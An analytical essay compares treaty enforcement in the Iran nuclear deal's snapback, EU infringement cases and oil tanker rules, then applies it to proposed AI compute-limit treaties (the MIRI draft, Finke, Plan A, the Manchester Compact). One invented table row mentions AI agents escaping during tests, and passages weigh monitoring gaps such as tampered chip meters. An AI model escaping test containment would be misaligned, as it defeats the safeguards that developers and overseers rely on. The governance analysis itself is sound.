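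The panel's mandate was due to run out in late September. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend it, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had never done any work. The Council had not appointed its experts because it could do so only by consensus, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026).

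In March the Council had voted by the same count, 11 to 2 with two abstentions, to hold a meeting about the sanctions. That vote passed because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Western governments could therefore keep discussing the sanctions in the Council but could not get the Council to monitor them.

| Step | Whose agreement it needed | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
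| Restoring the old sanctions resolutions | Nobody's, once the relief vote had failed | Done |
| Choosing a chair for the committee | Every Council member | Not done |
| Appointing the expert panel | Every Council member | Not done |
| Extending the panel's mandate | Nine members, with no veto | Vetoed |
| Applying the sanctions | Each government | Russia and China refuse to recognise them |
| Inspecting the bombed sites | Iran | Not done |

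The negotiators had made only the first step automatic. They could have made some of the others automatic too, for example by naming a chair in advance or giving the panel a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee has no fixed term, so Russia and China cannot abolish it by vetoing an extension, but they can leave it with nothing to do.

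No wording of the deal could have made Russia and China cut their trade with Iran. Davenport warned before the sanctions returned that the Council depends on governments to apply its decisions and has little power to compel them. The United States accuses the two countries of opposing the panel because it would have exposed their dealings with Iran. France has said it will study other ways of enforcing the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up after Russia vetoed the panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team could report violations, but Russia and China would not have to cooperate with it.

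### Inspections after the strikes

The loss of inspections came before snapback and had a different cause. Iran has kept the IAEA out of the bombed sites since June 2025, although it has sometimes let inspectors visit undamaged ones such as the Bushehr power station. The agency has said Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but inspectors have not been able to verify what happened to it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear facilities again. A ceasefire in April ended the large-scale fighting, at least for now.

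On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions, but Council action is unlikely this time, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

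At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to grant access immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). When the Council discussed Iran again on 7 December, Iran's envoy said there was no legal basis to do so, as Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) reports. The United States accused Russia and China of breaking the sanctions and trying to hide it, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. acusa a Rusia y China en la ONU* (2026).

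Sanctions can give a government a reason to admit inspectors, but Iran had just seen two countries bomb the places that inspectors used to visit, and it could use access as a bargaining tool. Snapback also offered little in return for cooperation, because it had made the sanctions easy to restore but hard to lift. Russia pointed out in its letter that Resolution 2231 contained no procedure for lifting them a second time. The United States said diplomacy could still remove them, but that would presumably take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

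### A snapback rule for AI

Negotiators of a cap on training compute could borrow the principle that a penalty takes effect unless the parties vote to stop it. They would first need benefits that could be suspended. The most practical are deliveries of new chips and access to rented computing power, because a few suppliers control them and can stop providing them quickly. A country receiving neither under the treaty would lose nothing when the penalty took effect, much as Iran had little to lose by 2025.

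The penalty should increase with the size of the violation, so that governments are willing to use it for small ones. If the cap were 100 units and a laboratory used 110, its country might lose a month's deliveries. If the laboratory used 300, the country might lose all deliveries and all rented computing until it corrected the violation.

Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would each need the power to trigger an automatic penalty against the other. Only Iran faced such a penalty under the nuclear deal, and the United States could leave in 2018 without facing one. An AI treaty could release China from some of its obligations if an American president stopped promised chip deliveries. The treaty should also settle in advance whether a government that has left it, or is itself in breach, may still file a complaint, since both attempts at snapback against Iran led to arguments over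 this question.

Some complaints would be wrong or malicious, and a government's belief that its rival is cheating is a poor standard of proof when the two are racing. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country breaks the cap in a given year. Sensors raise an alarm in 90 percent of the years with a violation and in 5 percent of the years without one. After an alarm, the probability that the country has cheated is

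0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475) ≈ 49 percent.

A heavy penalty after the first alarm would punish an innocent country about half the time. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also indicates a violation, the probability that the violation is real rises to 94 percent. The treaty could therefore prescribe a mild, reversible measure after the first alarm and reserve heavier ones for confirmed violations.

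The Iran deal allowed 35 days for the dispute process and 30 for the Council, or 65 in all. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in responding makes cooperation unsustainable eight months sooner. A three-month training run would be more than two-thirds finished after 65 days, even if the developer's rivals had complained on the day it began. Thirty days is therefore too long to wait for the first measure, though it may be reasonable for the heaviest one. An AI treaty could allow benefits to be suspended before the dispute is heard.

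| Day | Step | What happens unless the parties vote otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A party files a complaint with its evidence | Suppliers pause deliveries of new chips to the accused |
| 3 | Inspectors ask to enter the site | A refusal counts as a confirmed violation |
| 14 | A standing technical panel reports | Deliveries resume if it finds no violation; if it finds one, providers also cut off rented computing |
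| 30 | The penalty comes up for review | Each of the other parties may carry out one matching training run under inspection |
| After correction | Inspectors confirm that the accused has complied | The benefits return within 30 days |

The accused country would have no vote, and the panel's members would already be in office when the complaint arrived, so nobody could block the process by refusing to appoint them. A false alarm would delay an innocent country's chips by two weeks, and suppliers could make up the missed deliveries. To discourage malicious complaints, the treaty could suspend for one year a party's right to pause deliveries if the panel had rejected two of its complaints. The rule on refusing inspectors is riskier, because a state may have military secrets to protect at the site. It would be fair only if the parties had agreed beforehand on exactly what inspectors could see.

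The right to complain should also last as long as the benefits do. The Europeans had to use snapback by October 2025 or lose it, and they sent their notice while talks with Iran were continuing. A fixed expiry date would put the parties to an AI treaty under the same pressure, and a government that wanted to cheat could wait until the date had passed.

Speed would not help much if most of the delay was political. More than six years passed between Iran's first breaches and the European notice, because the Europeans hoped to save the deal and knew that snapback would probably end it. A government that depended on its rival's restraint in AI might hesitate for the same reason. Letting the technical panel start the process itself would reduce that hesitation, but governments may not want to give it that power.

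If the accused were a small state, its suppliers could impose such a penalty within days. If it were China, the United States and its allies would probably impose the penalty, since they control most of the supply and many already want to restrict sales to China. Countries that profit from those sales might look for legal objections, as Russia and China did for Iran.

If the accused were the United States, most of the penalty would disappear, because suspending deliveries would require the American government to act against itself, or its allies to act against it. China could still carry out the matching training run without anyone else's cooperation, but that run would be dangerous too, like the one it was answering.

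## Regimes that combine assistance with penalties

An automatic penalty like the one in the Iran deal harms a government that cannot control its own companies as much as it harms one that is cheating. The alternative is to offer help first and penalize only the governments that still don't comply. Tallberg (*Paths to Compliance*, 2002) argues that the managerial and enforcement theories each describe one part of such a system, and that each part works less well without the other. His main evidence comes from the European Union, which opened more than 800 cases a year against its own members in the two decades he studied. By comparison, members of the World Trade Organization brought about 30 a year against each other.

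### The European Union's procedure

The EU harmonizes its members' policies mainly through directives, which each member state must write into its own law, usually within two years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tries to prevent violations by making compliance easier. It helps poorer regions pay for the changes, gives new members extra time and publishes guidance on unclear rules. It then looks for violations, mostly through complaints from citizens and companies, because its own staff is too small to monitor every member.

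When the European Commission suspects a violation, it first talks to the government informally, which clears up misunderstandings. If that fails, it sends a letter of formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" setting out its legal case, and finally refers the case to the European Court of Justice. Between 1978 and 2000 it sent 15,577 letters of formal notice to the twelve longest-standing members. Only 38 percent of these cases reached a reasoned opinion, and 11 percent reached the Court. If a government ignores a judgment, the Commission can repeat the three formal steps, and since 1993 the Court has been able to impose a fine at the end. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed 21 fines of 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day. Only Greece held out until it had to pay, in a case about waste dumping in Crete.

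Tallberg's figures for the 1,900 cases that the Commission closed in 1999 show how early most governments gave way or cleared themselves.

| Last step before the case closed | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal talks | 763 | 40% |
| Letter of formal notice | 593 | 31% |
| Reasoned opinion | 435 | 23% |
| Referral to the Court | 40 | 2% |
| Judgment, or a later step | 69 | 4% |

Both schools could cite these figures as support. Governments settled 94 percent of the cases without going to court, as a managerialist would expect, but they also knew what would happen if they refused. Better evidence comes from the years before 1993, when a government that ignored a judgment risked only another judgment, and unimplemented judgments accumulated. Once fines became possible, governments settled many of these old cases, which advice and legal rulings had not been enough to settle. One was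 a case against France that the Court had decided eleven years earlier. But the Commission could never have taken 1,900 cases a year to court, so the threat of fines was credible partly because talks had already dealt with most violations.

Tallberg also finds that the violations had both causes that the two schools emphasise. EU rules on air pollution followed German practice, so Germany had little to change, whereas Spain faced an expensive overhaul and refused to put the rules into law. This fits the argument that deeper commitments create more temptation to cheat. In Finland, by contrast, the partly self-governing Åland Islands had to pass their own versions of some laws, and their delays put the whole country in breach. After Finland found a way to deal with this, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

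### Oil tankers

Until the 1950s, after an oil tanker delivered its cargo, the crew would fill some of the empty tanks with sea water as ballast, wash out the others, and dump the oily water before reaching the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that the oil left in the tanks was about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers were dumping a million tons or more a year.

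Governments first limited these discharges in 1954, through the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil*. As later amended, the convention allowed a tanker more than 50 miles from land to release at most 60 litres of oil per mile and 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage. For a tanker that carried 100,000 tons, the voyage limit was less than 7 tons, so a captain who dumped all 400 tons would release 60 times the limit. Downs and colleagues, drawing on Mitchell's research, report that discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit between 1954 and 1978.

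These limits were hard to enforce. Someone had to catch the ship dumping oil on the open sea, and only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute violations of the per-mile limit. Port inspectors in oil-exporting countries could assume that a tanker arriving with clean tanks had dumped its oil, but those countries probably had little reason to check, since the oil washed up on other countries' beaches.

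In 1978 governments agreed to regulate the ships' equipment as well. Large new tankers had to have separate ballast tanks, so that the water never touched the oil. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and did nothing for the owner. Shipowners broke the discharge limits, although meeting them through careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil a voyage. Part of the reason may be that the oil often belonged to someone else.

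Tanker owners obeyed the equipment rule because a missing tank is easy to find and a tanker without one can hardly do business. An inspector can see the tanks during construction or in any port. Under RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*, inspectors start with the ship's certificate and look further only if something seems wrong. A port can detain a ship that breaks the rule until it no longer threatens the environment. Each day of detention costs the operator about $20,000. At that rate, detention would take 250 days to cost as much as the tanks, but the ship must stay until its owner fixes the problem. If it leaves without the fix, the next port can detain it too.

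A managerialist would say that governments solved the problem by writing a better rule. In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell credits the new rule with making violations visible, using existing inspection systems, and preventing discharges instead of punishing them afterwards. The older fines had achieved little because nobody could prove most of the violations. An enforcement theorist would point to the power to detain ships, which Mitchell also considers important. Without it, inspectors could have identified the tankers that lacked the tanks but could not have stopped them from leaving. The threat of detention explains why owners spent $5 million on something they did not want. Because governments made violations easier to detect and strengthened the penalties at the same time, the case can't show how much each change contributed. But it does show that compliance with a demanding rule can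 be high, which the selection effect alone would not predict.

A ship with the right equipment can still pollute. Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue* reports fines totalling $3.1 million against two companies for offences that included falsifying records aboard the tanker *Evridiki*. In *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*, Chen criticises the rules meant to stop ships from carrying harmful species in their ballast water. Regulators check that a ship's treatment system has a certificate, but not whether the water it releases is clean.

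### Help first, penalties later

The EU's experience suggests that regimes should offer help first, while maintaining a credible threat of penalties. Tallberg finds the same pattern in the Montreal Protocol, where consultation and aid dealt with most violations. Russia's persistent failures to comply ended only after institutions connected with the treaty threatened penalties.

Offering help also makes it easier to tell why a government is in breach. Suppose 100 governments break a treaty, 70 because they cannot comply and 30 because they do not want to. If the other parties punish all of them immediately, 70 percent of the penalties fall on governments that were trying to comply. Suppose they instead offer six months of help, which enables 80 percent of the struggling governments to comply and persuades 10 percent of the cheats. Of the 41 governments still in breach, 27 (66 percent) are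 cheats. After another six months with the same success rates, about 27 governments are left, and 90 percent of them are cheats. The parties can now aim their penalties much better, but the cheats have had a year to benefit from their violations, which is the whole response window in Gan's example.

This approach therefore depends on having time to escalate. The EU usually has that time because implementing a directive late seldom does irreparable harm. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026), governments that received a letter of formal notice in September had two months just to reply. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, estimate that a case takes about two years to go from that letter to the Court. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a country's computing power would increase sixteenfold in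 those two years.

An AI treaty could borrow from the tanker rules, under which port authorities detain the ship first and discuss repairs afterwards. The parties could require a developer to pause a disputed training run immediately, then send engineers to help if the problem was a faulty meter or an untrained regulator. A short pause would do little harm to an innocent developer. It would also matter less, at first, whether the government was unable or unwilling to comply.

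Before imposing a heavier penalty, the parties would still have to decide whether the violation was a choice or the result of incapacity. Tallberg counts a violation as incapacity only if the central government could not have secured compliance on its own. If it could have but gave in to a lobby, he treats the violation as a choice. By this test, an American president would lack capacity if Congress refused to pass a cap on training, but Chinese leaders would be choosing to violate the treaty if they spared their companies to avoid slowing the economy. The Chinese government might reasonably object that the United States was using Congress as an excuse.

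### Great powers without a shared court

Someone also has to judge such disputes. EU members rarely take each other to court, because they fear retaliation and prefer to let the Commission do it. The Commission wins about 90 percent of the judgments. Citizens and companies can also sue a government under EU law in its own national courts, and governments find those courts' rulings hard to ignore. The United States and China share no court with comparable power over both. Under an AI treaty, the accuser would usually be a rival that stood to gain from a ruling against the accused.

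A state's power affects its compliance even where there is a court. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, analysed more than 6,300 violations of EU law and found that powerful members were the most likely to commit them. Small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Capacity also mattered among powerful members, since Britain complied much better than Italy, which had similar political power but a far less efficient bureaucracy. States also differ in how they respond to judgments. Börzel (2012) notes that Portugal tends to settle early, while Italy and Belgium have held out even after a second conviction. In July 2026, the Commission decided to take France and three other countries to court over cybersecurity rules, according to The News International's *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules* (2026).

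A neutral prosecutor may also become reluctant to bring cases. Kelemen and Pavone found that the number of cases the Commission opened fell by 67 percent between 2004 and 2018, and the number it referred to the Court fell by 87 percent. After about two dozen interviews, mostly with EU officials, they concluded that the Commission had held back because it needed governments to support its proposals for new laws. *Why noncompliance* (Börzel 2021) argues instead that members have broken EU law less often since 1994. Both may be true, but a gradual improvement in behaviour would not explain why the fall in cases began abruptly when a new Commission took office in 2004.

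The Commission has since referred more cases to the Court, but it has not gone back to opening more. It referred 71 cases and opened 552 in 2025 (Bonini 2026, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*), compared with 34 referrals in 2016 and 643 new cases in 2018 (Kelemen and Pavone). The Commission says it resolved 95 percent of cases before referral in the first seven months of that year, about the same share as in 1999. A high share of early settlements can therefore mean either that governments gave way or that the prosecutor was lenient. An AI secretariat that depended on Washington and Beijing for its budget would have even more reason to be lenient.

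States can combine help with threats without a court. *Securing Compliance with Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Fulton, 1997) describes the mix of threats and aid, including 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year, behind the 1994 deal that froze North Korea's reactors. But North Korea was poor and needed the oil, much as Russia needed foreign money in the 1990s. The United States and China need little aid from each other, so neither would lose much if the other withdrew it, though chips are the main exception.

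### Rules for AI that are easy to check

Even if negotiators can't give rivals a shared court, they can choose rules that leave less for a court to decide. In *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Mitchell (2006) cites a comparison between the Montreal Protocol and the treaty on trade in endangered species. The protocol was easier to enforce partly because few factories made ozone-damaging chemicals, while millions of people could sell a rare animal. In AI, the few companies that make advanced chips are like the chemical factories, and researchers with ideas for better training methods are more like the animal traders.

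The table gives invented examples of how a treaty could replace a rule on conduct with one on equipment.

| Rule on conduct | Rule on equipment | What the equipment rule would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training run above 100 units | Large data centres may use only chips with a working meter | Unregistered chips, and meters that someone has tampered with |
| Developers must stop AI agents from escaping during tests | Dangerous tests may take place only on computers with no outside connection | Tests that nobody recognised as dangerous |
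| No research on more efficient training | None that would leave ordinary AI research alone | Nearly everything |

Inspectors could give a data centre a certificate after counting its chips and testing the meters. Chipmakers, power companies and cloud customers could then refuse to deal with any large site without one, so most of the checking would happen during ordinary business, as it does in shipyards and ports. Disputes would also be simpler, because it is easier to agree on whether a meter works than on what counts as a training run.

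But a tanker has to visit foreign ports, where other governments can inspect and detain it without asking the country where it is registered. Because a data centre stays in one country, other governments can check its chips when they cross a border, but after that they need the host government's permission. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless they receive a new code every few months, which would create a regular check similar to a port visit. China would be unlikely to accept this if American companies issued the codes. Aarne and Petrie point out that chips that block forbidden training can also slow down the other parties' response to a violation.

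Another difficulty is that most chips already in data centres would have no suitable meter. The tanker rules let owners of older ships choose between separate ballast tanks and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil, but required both on ships built after 1982. An AI treaty could likewise accept cameras and regular chip counts at existing data centres, and require meters on every chip sold after a certain date. Companies replace AI chips much sooner than shipowners replace tankers, so the older chips would matter less each year.

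## How proposed AI agreements deal with violations

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty also relies on rules about equipment. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that fears companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries join over time. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, but they want a text to be ready in case that changes.

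### What the MIRI draft limits

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft's limit. By the enforcement school's measure, the draft is much deeper than any arms control treaty discussed so far.

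To prevent secret training, the draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about four years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. They could pass 10²² in about two weeks, however, so an unmonitored cluster could carry out a medium-sized run without the approval that the draft requires.

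Better training methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in just over five months what used to take them four years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI models more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This may be feasible, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

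The draft leaves less room for the excuses that Chayes and Chayes would accept. Its definition of a training run covers initial training, fine-tuning and learning by trial and error, but apparently not the computation a laboratory uses to generate training data with an older model. Any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose, so a company that misread the rules would be in the same legal position as a government trying to dominate the world.

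### From a complaint to an attack

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the response to a suspected breach still begins much as a managerialist would want. A government that suspects a breach sends its concern to the accused country, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they used as a model, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation is not good enough, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can approve an inspection of the suspected site. The host country must then let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

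The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The procedure could work well against a third country, but not against the two countries most able to break the limits. A snapback rule would avoid this problem, but the draft has the opposite default. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

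*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order an inspection, and the accused government could not veto it. This would make the United States and China less likely to join, because other governments could vote to inspect their military sites.

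If the Council is deadlocked, the MIRI draft still lets a government act alone. A party with "credible evidence" that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. It should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack, but either of its two members could veto criticism of its own attack.

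In a dispute between the United States and China, the accuser would impose any penalty by itself. The United States already keeps its best chips from China, so it would have less left to withhold before it had to consider force.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

An attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite three main precedents for using force against a weapons programme: the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010; the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are poor evidence of whether a government would use force against a country that does. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites in Iran after the 2025 strikes.

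The promise not to retaliate would be hard to rely on, because a government that had broken the treaty's central rule could easily break this promise too. The legal basis for an attack is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. The attacker would also be the one judging the evidence, and at the error rates in the earlier sensor-alarm example, a first alarm would be false about half the time.

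Scher and colleagues reply that a government that feared for its survival might attack even if the treaty did not mention force. They think it is safer for the treaty to state what would justify an attack and what limits would apply. They also hope a clear threat would deter even leaders who wrongly believed superintelligence would serve them, so that nobody would have to carry out the threat.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists weak deterrence as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He concedes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce an agreement.

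Fear of AI makes a threat to sabotage a rival's project more believable, because disabling the project would reduce the danger. It does less for the credibility of a threat to resume training, which would add to the danger.

But a president would have to fear AI more to attack a nuclear power than to sign a treaty. Suppose a president believes that a rival's secret project has a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that air strikes would halve that risk. If the strikes had an 8 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which the president considers equally bad, they would cut the risk from the project by five percentage points but add an eight-point risk of war. The same president could reasonably have thought a 10 percent risk justified giving up some economic growth under the treaty. The decision to strike might also fall to a successor who was never as worried.

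Doubt about whether a government would carry out a threat can easily outweigh the threat's severity. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating if the rival would respond to a discovered breakout by racing. If the rival would instead attack, and the attack would leave the cheat as badly off as a country that waits while its rival advances, the chance needed falls only to 27 percent. But if the cheat expects an attack in only half of the cases its rival discovers, the chance needed rises to 54 percent.

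An attack would also have to come before training finished, because bombing the data centre afterwards might achieve very little. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest downloadable models occupy about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

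Scher and colleagues mention ways to punish a violator without bombing it, but leave them out of the draft. The two governments could install switches that let each of them permanently shut down the other's chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. But each country would worry that its rival might use the switches during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, especially if its own armed forces depended on those chips.

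### Leaving the treaty

The MIRI draft has no end date. A party can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first remove its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After it withdraws, other countries could still attack it if it started building superintelligence.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a treaty that would be much easier to leave. China and the members of NATO would sign a similar cap on training, which Finke recommends should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies when it will have served its purpose, and they mainly deal with members that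 want to leave before then.

Under Finke's proposal, a party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The main worry is that a country outside the treaty might buy enough chips to train a model at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider could start training. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which about seven in ten had a longer notice period.

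Finke warns that a treaty which takes away too much of a state's freedom makes violations more likely. The MIRI draft has this problem, because a government that wanted to leave legally would have to give up its chips first, so it might prefer to cheat. Finke's shorter notice would at least encourage such a government to announce its plans. But if the treaty had a fixed term, companies that expected it to lapse could spend its last months preparing large training runs, and the threat to end cooperation would deter less as the expiry date approached.

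Finke assumes that the great powers could not shut down each other's AI systems, and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation would be especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with those without it, but Finke is unsure they would.

### Plan A

Plan A also relies on the threat of destruction. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

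Plan A would allow much more AI development than the MIRI draft. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade at roughly the level of a human genius while researchers worked on safety. Inspectors would track 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited data centres. All AI research would be public, and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. Countries would deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that each could respond to a breach by destroying the others' computing power.

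The untracked 1.5 percent could matter. Nvidia will make roughly 6 million AI chips in 2026, and 1.5 percent of those is 90,000, which would probably provide more computing power than Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Publishing all research would also help developers who are behind catch up. In Gan's model, there is less time to respond to a breach when rivals are nearly equal.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong post, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter each other partly because each can detect an attack by radar and knows that the other can too. Under an AI agreement, the equivalent of a radar signal would be a judgment, by a panel of experts known for disagreeing with one another, that a rival might have crossed a line. A government might not dare to destroy data centres on that basis, and its rival would know this.

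In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A would still require a good deal of trust, for example in the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the bodies that settle disputes. The project concedes in its own assessment that many of the verification systems it needs don't exist yet. Friedman notes that the scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

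### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is much less demanding. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and is offering to help other countries evaluate models.

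The Compact has no limit on training, and the British announcement mentions no penalty or procedure for breaches. The agreement is close to purely managerial, since it depends on disclosure and expert review. If governments defined the first guardrail strictly, companies might have to hold back models that nobody could reliably control. As the guardrail stands, governments could disagree indefinitely about whether anyone had violated it.

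Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids binding British companies to rules that their competitors might reject, but Britain will not be able to show during the negotiations how the Compact would work in domestic law.

### What Washington and Beijing want

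Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs support from the United States and China. Neither is likely to object much to reporting incidents, since they have already agreed on a channel for handling them. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes broader rules less likely, although Xi called in November for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

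China had also seemed keener than the United States in the spring. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the two presidents' summit in May, but Washington did not make a matching announcement at the time. By September, worries about a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments have not agreed to anything that would prevent a training run.

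Some Americans distrust China's interest in AI arms control. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, NIPP (2026), argues that Beijing favours such agreements because it intends to cheat. On its account, American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The paper compares this with German behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet arms control. The two legal systems do differ, but past cheating by other countries is not evidence of what China plans. That history is a better argument for intrusive inspections than for refusing to negotiate. Chinese leaders also have a reason to distrust the United States, since American courts did not stop it from leaving the Iran deal while Iran was complying.

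### Which agreements come first

The enforcement school would expect governments to agree first to the shallowest commitments, which require the least of them, and to accept deeper ones only if violations were penalized. The table lists the proposals from shallowest to deepest and includes the incident channel between the United States and China for comparison.

| Agreement or proposal | What states would give up | Response to a breach | Status in December 2026 |
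| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | Almost nothing | Talks | Agreed in September |
| Manchester Compact | Some secrecy about risks and incidents | None specified | Britain hopes to agree it in 2027 |
| Plan A | Secret research, and superintelligence until 2040 | Possible destruction of the violator's computing power | A recommendation by researchers |
| Finke's treaty | Training runs above a cap for five years | Mainly a loss of reputation | A recommendation by a researcher |
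| MIRI draft | Most frontier training and research, with no end date | Questions, inspections, sanctions, then force | A draft by researchers |

The prediction has held so far, since the only agreement in force between the two governments is the shallowest and has no penalties. But a managerialist would also expect governments to start with something easy, so the agreement doesn't favour either theory. The deeper proposals mostly come with heavier penalties, but that shows only what their drafters think a deep agreement needs. Finke's treaty is the exception. If governments adopted a cap like Finke's and kept to it for several years with only their reputations at stake, that would be strong evidence against the enforcement theory.

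The managerial and enforcement schools differ more clearly about what happens after the first easy steps. Scher and colleagues outline a path from transparency to their full treaty, which they call hypothetical.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
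2. Each year they confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware they run on and where the data centres are. They also announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. The world uses the time gained to make superintelligence safe to build.
6. It puts those solutions into practice.

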